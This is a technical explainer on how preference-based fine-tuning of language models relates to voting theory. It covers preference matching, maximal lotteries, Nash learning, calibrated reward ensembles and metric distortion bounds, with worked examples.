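They call this preference matching. Let R(π) be the term that the developer adds to the reward of a response with probability π. If the policy above maximizes the objective, the derivative must be zero there, which gives R(π) + π · R′(π) = −ln π + constant. The solution is R(π) = −ln π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimal policy. The average of this term over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The method gives entropy a fixed weight in the objective and drops the starting policy.

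With two responses, preference matching reproduces the vote shares. With more, it reproduces random dictatorship only if people's first choices follow the Plackett-Luce model. This extension of the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is available. The running example violates this assumption because only 45% of people prefer A to B, yet A has more than twice as many first places as B. Preference matching would give 29/43/29 in this example, the same as the policy with an even start and a tilt strength of 1.

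Xiao and colleagues intend the method for questions of opinion with no single correct answer. If 5% of labelers chose a false statement, few people would want the model to repeat it 5% of the time.

### Why matching is difficult for text

Almost all possible texts are meaningless, and a reward for entropy encourages the policy to spread its probability over them. When Xiao and colleagues applied preference matching directly to the small language model OPT-1.3B, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. They report that the output no longer read like human writing. On the larger Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose only from 5.48 to 7.15.

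They therefore tried a conditional version that rewards entropy only for text that the starting policy gives a probability above a threshold, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. They fine-tuned both models and measured, on pairs of responses, how far the policy's relative probabilities were from the reward model's. This divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (about 41%).

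These two results come from different settings, equivalent to tilt strengths of 1 and 10. Across the six combinations of model and tilt strength tested, the best threshold reduced the divergence by 13% to 41%. Even the improved Llama-2-7B was far from matching the reward model. A policy that was completely certain about pairs on which the reward model was evenly split would have a divergence of only 0.69, if the logarithms are natural.

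The effect on variety is unclear. Measured entropy was lower than under standard RLHF in every setting, although the method is meant to reward entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrated the policy on likely responses. But the entropy figures appear to be averages per token, and the method's responses were more than twice as long in the two headline comparisons, so whole responses may not have become less varied.

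Comparing individual texts is also a doubtful test of whether minority views survive. In both models, the starting policy's relative probabilities for two sampled responses were usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's were much more even. Xiao and colleagues treat this as evidence of preference collapse in practice and suggest that differences in length may be a cause. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, so small differences compound. If two texts have 100 fragments each, and the average log-probability per fragment is −1.00 in the first and −1.05 in the second, the first text is about 148 times as likely. Yet the model may express the second text's position in many other wordings, and so take it just as often overall as the first's.

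Evidence about the positions models take would be more direct. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which language models often gave more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion on a question. This is much closer to how a strongly tilted policy behaves than to a lottery with the population's vote shares, but it does not show whether the tilt caused it.

### Do fine-tuned models lose diversity?

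*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the loss of diversity to the objective itself, arguing that maximizing expected reward concentrates a policy on few outcomes even when several are equally valid. Developers usually respond with early stopping, a higher sampling temperature or strong penalties for moving away from the starting policy. The paper instead proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability.

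The training data also affect how varied a model's answers are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. Across 13 models, 15 tasks and four measures of diversity, the effect of the same fine-tuning method depended on the data used in earlier stages. Making the models reason step by step before answering did not cause the loss of diversity, which was already present in their weights. A developer who sees little variety in a model's answers therefore can't conclude that the preference labels or the tilt strength caused it.

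*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models produce more varied output than their target data, and that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, can correct both too much and too little variety. Citing earlier work, it reports that preference optimization tends to reduce variety, but that in some model families the largest drop comes during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

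These diversity measures show how similar a model's outputs are to one another, but not whether its probabilities match a population's vote shares. A model could score well by phrasing the majority's position in a hundred ways, or score badly despite stating two positions in the correct 60–40 proportion because it used the same two sentences every time.

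## Which training methods aim at a lottery?

Standard fine-tuning reproduces a population's vote shares only if the tilt strength and the starting policy happen to be right for it. Some methods instead train the model toward a particular distribution. In Nash learning, the randomness comes from sampling the model's response. Other methods first draw a reward function or a person at random, then return a response that the function scores highly or the person prefers.

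### The vote-margin game

A maximal lottery is a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats in expected pairwise votes. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. It is the solution to a game in which two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins the vote margin, M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y), and the second loses the same amount. A lottery p is maximal if a player who draws from it never expects to lose:

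Σ_y Σ_z p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every lottery q

If one response wins all its pairwise votes, the best strategy is to name it every time. In the running example, B beats A by a margin of 0.10 and C by 0.30, so the maximal lottery gives B a probability of 100%.

Randomizing is necessary when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose 45 people rank the responses A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and 20 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 0.30, B beats C by 0.60, and C beats A by 0.10. A player who always names the same response loses to an opponent who names the one that beats it. The best lottery leaves every response with an expected margin of zero:

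- A: 0.30 · p(B) − 0.10 · p(C) = 0
- B: 0.60 · p(C) − 0.30 · p(A) = 0
- C: 0.10 · p(A) − 0.60 · p(B) = 0

The solution gives A a probability of 60%, B 10% and C 30%. In any three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets the highest probability here because only C beats it, and C is risky to choose because it loses to B by a large margin.

| Rule | A | B | C |
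|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Pair-and-person lottery | 37% | 38% | 25% |
| Highest Borda score wins | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that maximal lotteries lack monotonicity, which means a response can lose probability by gaining support. Suppose each response in the same cycle beats the next by 60 votes to 40, so each gets a third of the probability, and 10 of the 100 people rank the responses C, B, A. If these ten pretend to prefer A to B, A's margin over B doubles. A and B then fall to 25% each, while C, their favorite, rises to 50%. Even one of them lying alone would gain, whereas nobody can gain by lying under random dictatorship.

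### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes training a policy towards the equilibrium of such a game. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines the preference model's output as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first response to the second, which is the first response's vote share.

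Averaging the labels therefore does no harm. With randomly assigned labels, the preference model fits each pair's vote share, as happens with a single pair under the Bradley-Terry loss. It can fit all the shares at once because it doesn't have to give each response one score. The maximal lottery depends only on these shares, so as long as the labels determine every share, it doesn't matter how often each pair appeared. In the population where 60% rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the lottery gives A all the probability whatever the mix of pairs, whereas the Borda winner depended on that mix. Exact duplicates cause no trouble either, but Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that near-duplicates can change the lottery, no matter how similar they are.

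The policy in Nash learning maximizes the chance that its response beats one from the strongest opposing policy. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if the preference model counts an indifferent person as half a vote for each side. In practice developers add the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy, which makes the equilibrium unique but changes the lottery. If the opponent's policy is fixed, each player faces the same problem as in ordinary fine-tuning, with the chance of winning as the reward. The equilibrium therefore has a familiar form:

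π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · w(y)) / Z

Here w(y) is the chance that a random person prefers y to a response drawn from the policy π. It is a Borda score, except that the responses y is compared with change as the policy learns.

With two responses and a 60–40 vote, the two values of w always differ by 0.10. Starting from equal probabilities, a tilt strength of 10 gives 73/27 and a tilt strength of 50 gives 99/1. In the running example, a tilt strength of 10 gives 26/56/18, compared with 2/97/2 for the reward model. Nash learning with a moderate penalty therefore produces minority responses fairly often, but their frequencies still depend on the penalty and the starting policy. Kim and colleagues point out that without a penalty, Nash learning leads to the same preference collapse as standard training.

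Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that there may be no single text that beats every other possible text. They point to the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each win a majority against every response outside the group. For a request to summarize the French Revolution, this set might contain many good summaries. A maximal lottery could then randomize among wordings without ever selecting a response that states a minority's position.

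### The color experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favorite color. Each dataset had 2,048 synthetic comparisons between randomly drawn pairs of colors, each labeled by a randomly chosen member of an invented population.

One copy of the model went through standard RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Another learned by self-play, using an algorithm from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The second copy sampled several answers at a time, and each answer's reward was the average share of voters who preferred it to the others.

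| Population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 60% rank blue, red, green; 40% rank red, green, blue | Red, close to 100% | Blue, close to 100% |
| The same people, with green removed | Blue, close to 100% | Blue, close to 100% |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | Green, 100% | About 33% each |

The first population is the earlier 60–40 example with colors in place of letters, and standard training followed the Borda rule, as the theorem predicts. In the cycle, the three colors have equal Borda scores. Small random variations in sampling and training left green slightly ahead, and with no penalty the policy learned to always answer green. The color was therefore picked at random only once, during training, rather than each time the model answers.

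The self-play result is less conclusive than it looks. The software looked up the vote shares in the dataset, so the model did not have to learn them. The training also rewarded entropy and filled a tenth of each batch with colors drawn evenly, and an entropy reward alone would favor 33% for each color. That reward was not strong enough to override the clear winner in the other two populations, so the theory probably explains some of the result. An uneven cycle with a target of 60/10/30 would be a better test.

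Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite two summarization studies in which game-based methods did better than an RLHF baseline when a language model judged the results. These experiments on real text measured the quality of summaries, not how often each kind of response appears.

### Proportional shares from pairwise votes

The maximal lottery gives A zero probability in the running example, even though 45 people in 100 rank it first. Kim and colleagues designed a method to prevent this by requiring each response's probability to be at least a positive fraction α of its share of first places. They prove that neither choosing the response with the highest Borda score nor using a maximal lottery can guarantee that minimum for any α. Random dictatorship meets the requirement with α = 1, but it needs the first-place shares, which vote shares do not determine. The method therefore calculates which first-place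 shares are consistent with the votes, such as 20% to 55% for B in the running example, and builds a policy from that set.

The fraction α can depend on the population, so a group may still get much less than its proportional share. But the method needs only the pairwise votes. It also limits what a group can gain by lying, since only a group that includes everybody can make its favorite certain to win. A developer can adjust the method to shift probability towards a response that beats all others, if there is one.

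### Ensembles that split like the voters

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* uses ensembles in which the lottery draws a reward function instead of a response. An ensemble is perfectly calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of its functions that score one response higher equals the share of votes for that response. Halpern and colleagues measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares.

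In the running example, three reward functions that rank the responses as the three groups do, weighted 45%, 35% and 20%, are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the developer fine-tunes a policy on each function at a high tilt strength and draws one policy per request. The responses then appear 45%, 20% and 35% of the time, exactly as under random dictatorship. A strong tilt would have destroyed the lottery with a single reward function, but here it makes each policy choose its function's favorite response, and the draw among policies preserves the variety.

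But the developer cannot count on finding this ensemble. The earlier population in which nobody puts C first has the same vote shares, so an ensemble built on its rankings would be equally well calibrated but would never return C. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs does not guarantee the right shares of first choices.

Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/(4ε) reward functions are enough for an average squared error of at most ε, regardless of how many people or responses there are. In the proof, k people are drawn at random, and each person's own reward function gets a weight of 1/k. If a response's vote share is p, the share of this panel that prefers it has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The same bound holds for the average over all pairs, and at least one possible panel must do as well as the average panel. A typical error of ten percentage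 points corresponds to ε = 0.01 and requires 25 functions, while an error of five points requires 100.

Developers can't use the proof to build the ensemble, because they never see anyone's complete reward function. With one prompt and m responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are always enough for perfect calibration, but finding them is NP-hard even if the developer knows every vote share exactly. This is because an efficient method could also decide whether any population of consistent voters could produce a particular table of vote shares. That would in turn solve the problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards, which is known to be hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can find an exact solution in every case, but the result doesn't rule out good approximations.

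Calibration also allows individual functions to be extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing outliers need not add much error, but the guarantee is weak for divided populations. A function counts as an outlier only if its rate of disagreement with people is more than β times the lowest achievable rate, plus a margin (this β is a threshold, not the tilt strength). The average majority in MultiPref is 63%, so every function disagrees with people at least 37% of the time. A function can therefore be an outlier only if β is below 2.7, and for such values the theorem allows outliers to hold more than half of the total weight.

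Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time, the first on the vote fractions and each later one on the remaining error, and readjust all the weights after each addition. The method needs no names or groups, but it uses several labels per pair. In theory one label would be enough, because random variation in the votes raises the expected squared error by the same amount for every ensemble, but using only one would bring back the problem of memorization.

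They trained eight functions, starting from Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries contain human judgments, while the votes in PersonalLLM come from models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower calibration error than is possible for any single function that always backs one side of a pair. The improvement leveled off at about six functions.

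This is an easy test for a method meant to represent disagreement. A coin flip on every pair would also beat a single function wherever the majority is smaller than 75%, and an ensemble can imitate a coin flip by giving equal weight to a function and its reverse. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the ensembles learned which pairs people disagree on. Halpern and colleagues also had the functions rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that their rankings differed, though least for the Reddit summaries. A useful lottery needs rankings that differ, but rankings can differ without matching the ones people hold.

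### Drawing a person

A reward model can also take the person as an input. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a version in which everyone shares a small set of scoring functions, V, and person n has a list of weights, w_n. That person's reward is the weighted sum w_n · V. To run a lottery, the developer would draw a person and use that person's weights to steer a policy or to choose among several responses the model has written.

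Each training record must identify who gave the answer, so anonymous datasets can't be used. Each person must also give enough answers, but sharing the scoring functions keeps this number low. Freedman cites Shenfeld and colleagues' 2025 finding that as few as ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. If the weights capture people's favorites correctly, the draw gives 45/20/35 in the running example. Freedman's demonstration uses simulated annotators from different centuries, so it does not test how well the approach works with real people.

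Freedman proposes drawing a jury of several personal reward models and having them rank the candidate responses. Instant-runoff voting then picks a winner by repeatedly eliminating the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. A large jury averages out the randomness of the draw, just as a large number of labels does. Only a jury of one gives random dictatorship, and even then only responses the language model has written as candidates can win.

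The developer must also decide how long each drawn person stays in charge. The table compares three choices in the running example, assuming that the model always returns the drawn person's favorite.

| New person drawn for each | Same question twice in one conversation | Same question in two conversations | Responses to all users (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Different response 63.5% of the time | Different response 63.5% of the time | About 45% / 20% / 35% |
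| Conversation | Same response | Different response 63.5% of the time | About 45% / 20% / 35% |
| Model release | Same response | Same response | 100% for one of them |

Drawing a person for every prompt can produce combinations of answers that nobody supports. Suppose half of a town's residents want higher taxes and more buses, and the other half want neither. If a user asks about taxes and then about buses, and the model draws a person independently for each question, half the time it will recommend only one of the two. Users can also repeat a question until they get the answer they want. In the running example, a user who wants C would get it within five attempts 88% of the time.

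Drawing one person per conversation keeps the advice consistent within that conversation, but the software has to remember who was drawn, and two users may get opposite advice from the same model. Drawing one person per release removes these contradictions, but that person's preferences then decide every answer for every user until the next release. Before the draw, each response has the same chance of appearing as it does with one draw per conversation, but after the draw there is no variety left.

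Pairwise calibrated ensembles also require a choice about how often to draw a reward function. Halpern and colleagues suggest drawing one for each request, which preserves variety across many requests and is especially useful for creative work. For advice on connected questions, drawing one per conversation would be safer, since each reward function is meant to represent one coherent point of view.

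## Do the distortion guarantees of randomized voting carry over?

Some lotteries guarantee that the outcome's average distance from people's preferences is at most about three times that of the best option. This guarantee does not carry over to a model trained on labels from randomly assigned annotators, because fine-tuning that strongly favors high reward leads to the response with the highest Borda score, and the worst-case ratio for that rule grows with the number of responses.

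### Costs as distances

Suppose every person and every response has a position in some space. People rank the responses from nearest to farthest and report these rankings without error. The developer sees the rankings but not the space. A response's social cost is its average distance from the population. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the social cost of its choice to that of the best response, over all rankings and all spaces that fit them.

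The distances must obey the triangle inequality, so two candidates close to the same voter can't be far from each other. Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2021), who explain the condition this way in *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice*, admit that single-issue voters may not fit it. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, defend the framework on the grounds that the voting rule doesn't know the space. A low distortion therefore means that the rule does reasonably well in every space consistent with the votes, realistic or not.

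Theorists calculate a lottery's distortion from its expected cost over draws, as *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich and Postl, 2016) does. A lottery with a distortion of 3 can therefore pick a response a hundred times worse than the best one, provided it does so rarely.

### Two options

Suppose two options are a distance of 2 apart, and p is the majority's share of the vote. Majority rule does worst when the majority barely prefers its option and the minority strongly prefers the other. In the extreme case, the majority is halfway between the options, at distance 1 from each, and the minority is exactly at its own favorite, at distance 2 from the other. The voters' average distance is then p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from the winner and p from the loser, so the ratio is (2 − p)/p.

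No other placement is worse. Everyone who prefers the winner is at least 1 away from the loser, so the average distance to the loser is at least p. By the triangle inequality, each member of the minority is at most 2 farther from the winner than from the loser, so the average distance to the winner is at most 2(1 − p) greater than the average distance to the loser.

Random dictatorship, which is the same as the random-labeler protocol here, does worst in the opposite situation. Place the majority at its favorite and the minority halfway. The majority's option costs 1 − p on average and the minority's costs 1 + p. The lottery picks them with probabilities p and 1 − p, so its expected cost is

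p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 + p) = (1 − p)(1 + 2p)

Dividing by 1 − p, the cost of the better option, gives a ratio of 1 + 2p.

| Majority's vote share | Majority rule | Random dictatorship | Proportional to squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 55% | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| 62% | 2.23 | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| 75% | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 2.80 | 1.22 |

Random dictatorship has the better guarantee when the majority's share of the vote is below about 62%, and majority rule is better above that. In a close vote, the main danger is overriding a minority with stronger feelings, and a lottery gives that minority a chance. But the lottery also occasionally picks an option almost everyone dislikes, which becomes the main danger when the vote is lopsided.

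With two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. If A and B are the only responses in the running example, a reward model with a very strong tilt always returns B. Its worst-case ratio is 2.64, compared with 2.10 for the random-labeler protocol, and the whole difference comes from replacing the lottery with a fixed choice.

The last column of the table describes a rule that picks each option with probability proportional to the square of its votes. Anshelevich and Postl prove that its ratio never exceeds 2, the best possible guarantee for two options. Fine-tuning can reproduce this rule exactly. If the starting policy gives both responses equal probability and the tilt strength is 2, the odds between the responses are the square of their vote odds. At a tilt strength of 10, the ratio for a 55% majority rises again, to 2.44.

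All these worst cases rely on one group being almost indifferent. If everyone instead sits exactly at their favorite option, majority rule always picks the better one. Random dictatorship then has a ratio of 2p, or 1.10 for a 55% majority and 1.80 for a 90% majority. Whether the lottery protects anyone therefore depends on how strongly each side feels, which comparison labels do not record.

### Many options

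When the population is split evenly between two options, any deterministic rule can have a ratio of 3, because it has to pick one and the other may be better. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, proved that a deterministic rule can keep the ratio to at most 3 for any number of options.

Plurality Veto, a later rule with the same guarantee, starts by giving each response one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing a point from their least favorite response that still has points, and the last response to lose all its points wins. In the running example, B wins regardless of the order in which people take their turns.

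Random dictatorship has almost the same worst case. Let f_y be the fraction of people whose favorite is y, and D_y the distance between y and the best response. Choosing y instead of the best response raises the average cost by at most (1 − f_y) · D_y, because it doesn't raise the cost for people who like y most. The lottery's expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of f_y · (1 − f_y) · D_y. The people whose favorite is y are also at least D_y/2 from the best response, so the best response costs at least half the sum of f_y · D_y. Together these bounds give

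expected cost / best cost ≤ 3 − 2 · f_min

where f_min is the smallest share of first places among responses that have any. With n voters, f_min can be as low as 1/n, which gives Anshelevich and Postl's bound of 3 − 2/n. That is 2.98 for 100 people, and they show that the bound is tight.

In the running example, the formula guarantees a ratio of at most 2.6, since B has the fewest first places with 20%. The worst ratio over all spaces that fit the rankings is 2.19 for random dictatorship and 2.64 for choosing B outright, so the lottery has the better guarantee here.

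Other lotteries do better than random dictatorship in the worst case. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) combined maximal lotteries with a variant of random dictatorship to guarantee a distortion of at most 2.753. That was the best guarantee until August 2026, when *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) and *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) independently reached 2.5. Both used an equal mixture of a maximal lottery and a randomized version of Plurality Veto. In the same month, *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) reached 2.1441.

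The best distortion guarantee is now 2.1248, from the paper by Cai and colleagues, which first appeared in September 2026 with a slightly weaker bound. Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved in 2021 that no lottery can guarantee less than about 2.1126. The exact optimum is still unknown, but the remaining gap is only about 0.012 (*Tree Plurality Veto*, 2026).

The newest rules extend the game behind maximal lotteries. In the game for a stable 2-lottery, one player draws two responses from a lottery, the other names a challenger, and a random person picks their favorite of the three. Shah makes the number of draws random, and Cai and colleagues use a more general formula for how hard a challenger is to beat.

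Both papers relied heavily on AI. Shah guided GPT-5.6 Sol to all his proofs and then verified them. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, and a computer program checks the last part of their proof. The results are very recent, but the comparison with Borda would change little if the distortion were 2.5 instead of 2.12.

### What Borda costs

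The Borda winner can be much worse than the best response, as in the earlier population where 60% rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If all three responses appear equally often, B has the highest Borda score. Suppose B and C are at the same point, a distance of 2 from A, with the majority at A and the minority halfway between the two points. Then the average cost is 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B, which is four times as high.

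Adding responses makes this worse. Suppose there are 100 equally likely responses, and 98% of people rank A first, B second and the other 98 below them. The remaining 2% rank B first and A last. B still has the higher Borda score, because everyone prefers it to the 98 others, while the 2% rank A below all of them. With the same placement as before, the average distance from people to A is 0.02 and to B is 1.98, which is 99 times as far. The 98 extra responses could even be paraphrases of one another.

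For m equally likely responses, Borda's distortion is exactly 2m − 1. To see why it can't be higher, let s be the fraction of people who prefer the Borda winner to the best response. Each of them gives the winner at most m − 1 more Borda points than the best response, and everyone else gives it at least one point fewer. The winner has at least as many points overall, so s(m − 1) ≥ 1 − s, and therefore s ≥ 1/m. By the two-option argument, the ratio is at most (2 − s)/s, which is then at most 2m − 1. Populations like the one above can come arbitrarily close to this limit.

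If the responses are not equally likely, the ratio in this kind of example can come arbitrarily close to 4/w − 1, where w is the combined share of the pool that A and B make up. This limit is 5 for three equally likely responses, but it rises to 199 if A and B make up only 2% of the pool. A language model can write an unlimited number of responses, so no fixed m bounds the ratio.

Changing the number of points for each rank wouldn't solve the problem. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) report in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that the distortion of every such scoring rule grows at least in proportion to √(log m). At the time of their survey, nobody had found one whose distortion grew more slowly than m.

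| Rule | How a developer could get it | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score | Bradley-Terry reward model, very strong tilt | 2m − 1 |
| Copeland | Population-majority labels, very strong tilt | 5 |
| Maximal lottery | Nash learning without a penalty | 3, in expectation |
| Plurality Veto | Full rankings from everyone | 3 |
| Random dictatorship | Draw a person and adopt their favorite | 3 − 2/n, in expectation |

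Random dictatorship and the best deterministic rule have nearly the same worst-case distortion, so giving up the lottery need not make the guarantee much worse. Choosing the Borda winner instead raises the worst-case distortion from 3 to 199 when there are 100 responses. With many responses, most of the increase therefore comes from the voting rule that training follows. A developer could improve the guarantee by changing that rule, without bringing back randomness.

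### What comparison labels allow

The best lotteries need more information than pairwise labels contain. Even with unlimited labels, no lottery that depends only on the vote shares can guarantee a ratio below 3. Charikar and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries guarantee a ratio of 3. For deterministic rules with the same information, *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) shows that the best possible guarantee lies between 3.112 and 3.932. Chan, Lin and Wang have since improved on that work in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026).

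| What the rule knows | Best deterministic rule | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Which response wins each pairwise vote | 5 | 4 |
| The vote share for every pair | 3.11 to 3.93 (2025 bounds) | 3 |
| Everyone's full ranking | 3 | 2.113 to 2.125 |

If a developer has only vote shares, a lottery therefore improves the best possible distortion guarantee by less than one. Collecting more informative labels could improve it by about as much. Cai and colleagues prove that a stable 2-lottery has a distortion of 7/3, or about 2.33, and it requires only how often each response is the favorite in a group of three. Developers could collect this information by asking annotators to pick the best of three responses, without having them rank everything.

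### When utilities sum to one

The distance model puts everyone's costs on a common scale. An older model instead gives each person non-negative utilities that add up to 1 across the m responses, so everyone has equal weight. In this model, distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the rule's choice.

In this model, the distortion of the best deterministic rule grows in proportion to m². Anshelevich and colleagues explain that choosing the response with the most first places achieves this growth rate. The winner has at least 1/m of the first places, and each person who put it first values it at 1/m or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m², while no response can have an average utility above 1.

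Randomization helps much more here than in the distance model. Shah reports that the distortion of the best lottery grows only in proportion to √m. Even picking a response uniformly at random guarantees a distortion of at most m, because the average utility across responses is 1/m. This rule ignores the votes and still has a better worst case than every deterministic voting rule, so these bounds may be a poor measure of everyday performance.

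Borda's distortion has no finite bound in this model. Suppose three equally large groups rank four responses in the orders ABCD, CBDA and DBAC. Everyone ranks B second, so it has the highest Borda score. If everyone values their favorite at 1 and the other responses at 0, B's average utility is zero, while each of the others averages one third. Random dictatorship would never choose B, so it would achieve an average utility of one third.

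In both models, therefore, Borda has a much worse guarantee than the best deterministic rule, but the benefit of a lottery differs. With distances, a lottery lowers the ratio from 3 to about 2.12 at best. With utilities that sum to one, it changes how fast the ratio grows.

### A good average and a bad draw

Random dictatorship can have an expected ratio below 3 and still sometimes pick a response far worse than the best one. Suppose that two responses are 2 units apart, 99 of 100 people sit exactly at the first, and the last person sits halfway between them but slightly prefers the second. The average distance is 0.01 to the first response and 1.99 to the second, which is 199 times as far. Random dictatorship picks the second response once in a hundred draws on average, so its expected ratio is 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 199 = 2.98. With n people arranged the same way, the average distance to the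 second response is 2n − 1 times the average distance to the first, but the expected ratio stays below 3.

To account for this risk, theorists also compare the expected square of the cost with the square of the best cost. This ratio, the squared distortion, is about 397 in the example. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) shows that squared distortion has no upper limit under random dictatorship. Fain and colleagues designed their three-person mechanism to keep squared distortion below a constant. Under their mechanism, the lone dissenter in the example can win only if drawn at least twice. If the organizers may draw the same person again, that happens about 3 times in 10,000, and the squared distortion falls to about 13.

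*Concentration of Distortion* (2020) examines how much each additional sampled voter reduces the risk of a bad outcome. When a rule counts every voter, the outcome doesn't depend on chance, and Copeland's rule guarantees a distortion of at most 5. Additional training labels also reduce the effect of chance, but they bring a standard reward model closer to the Borda rule, whose distortion has no fixed bound.

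Maximal lotteries are much safer than random dictatorship. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that any response a maximal lottery can select has a total distance from the voters at most 4 + √17 (about 8.12) times that of the best response, whereas the limit of 3 applies only to the average over draws. They also show that a rule can draw from a short published list, whose length doesn't depend on the number of voters or options, and still keep the expected ratio below 3. In principle, a developer could therefore keep a few fixed responses to a prompt and pick one at random with equal probability, though the improvement over 3 may be tiny.

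### One training run, one model

We could describe RLHF as a lottery, since a different draw of labelers would have produced a different model. A guarantee on expected distortion would then average over these hypothetical training runs, but the developer releases only one model.

Suppose 55% of people prefer one of two responses, and the released model always returns the response that received more labels. The middle column of the table gives the worst expected ratio over hypothetical training runs, and the last column gives the worst ratio that users of a single released model could face.

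| Labels on the pair | Chance of releasing the minority's choice | Worst expected ratio over runs | Worst ratio for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 2.10 | 3.44 |
| 11 | 37% | 2.04 | 3.44 |
| 101 | 16% | 2.38 | 3.44 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2.64 | 2.64 |

With one label, the average ratio over runs is the same as for random dictatorship. In the placement where that average is 2.10, a model has a ratio of 1 if it returns the majority's response and 3.44 (1.55/0.45) if it returns the minority's. Users of a model that returns the minority's response gain nothing from the better model that the developer might have trained.

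More labels make it less likely that a model is trained on an unlucky sample, but they also remove the randomness that protected a minority with strong feelings. With unlimited labels, every training run leads to the same choice, so averaging over runs no longer improves the guarantee.

A guarantee that holds in expectation is more useful when the draws are repeated after release. Charikar and colleagues point out that people may reasonably fear bad luck in an important one-off decision, but that a lottery's probabilities can also represent shares, as when a city divides a budget among projects or officials take turns in office. A model that samples a new response for each request is similar. If it returns the two responses 55% and 45% of the time, its average cost over many requests will be close to the lottery's expected cost.

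A single released model can also average out luck across prompts. If it has memorized one random label for each of thousands of unrelated questions, it will give the minority's answer to some and the majority's to others, and its total cost will be close to the expected total. But anyone who cares about one particular question will get the same answer every time. If the model has instead learned a general rule from a small group of labelers, bad luck in the choice of labelers can affect thousands of answers.

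## What changes when people's choices are noisy?

The distortion bounds for exact rankings assume that a person who barely prefers a response picks it as reliably as someone who can't stand the alternative. People are probably less consistent when a choice matters little to them. If so, a vote share contains some information about how strongly people feel.

Gölz and colleagues analyze a model in which each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. A person prefers y to z with probability

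σ(η · (u(y) − u(z)))

where σ is the logistic function and η is the choice precision. At η = 5, people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, but they choose one worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 only 62% of the time. Distortion is again a worst-case ratio of average utilities, and the bounds assume unlimited labels.

Suppose that everyone in the running example values their favorite at 1 and their last choice at 0, that the 35 people who favor C value B at 0.8, and that η is 5. If the 45 people who favor A value B at 0.2, B gets 55% of the votes against A, as it does with exact rankings. If they value B at 0.8, they pick it over A 27% of the time, and its vote share rises to 66%. Their rankings are the same in both cases, but the vote shares now also reflect how strongly they prefer A to B.

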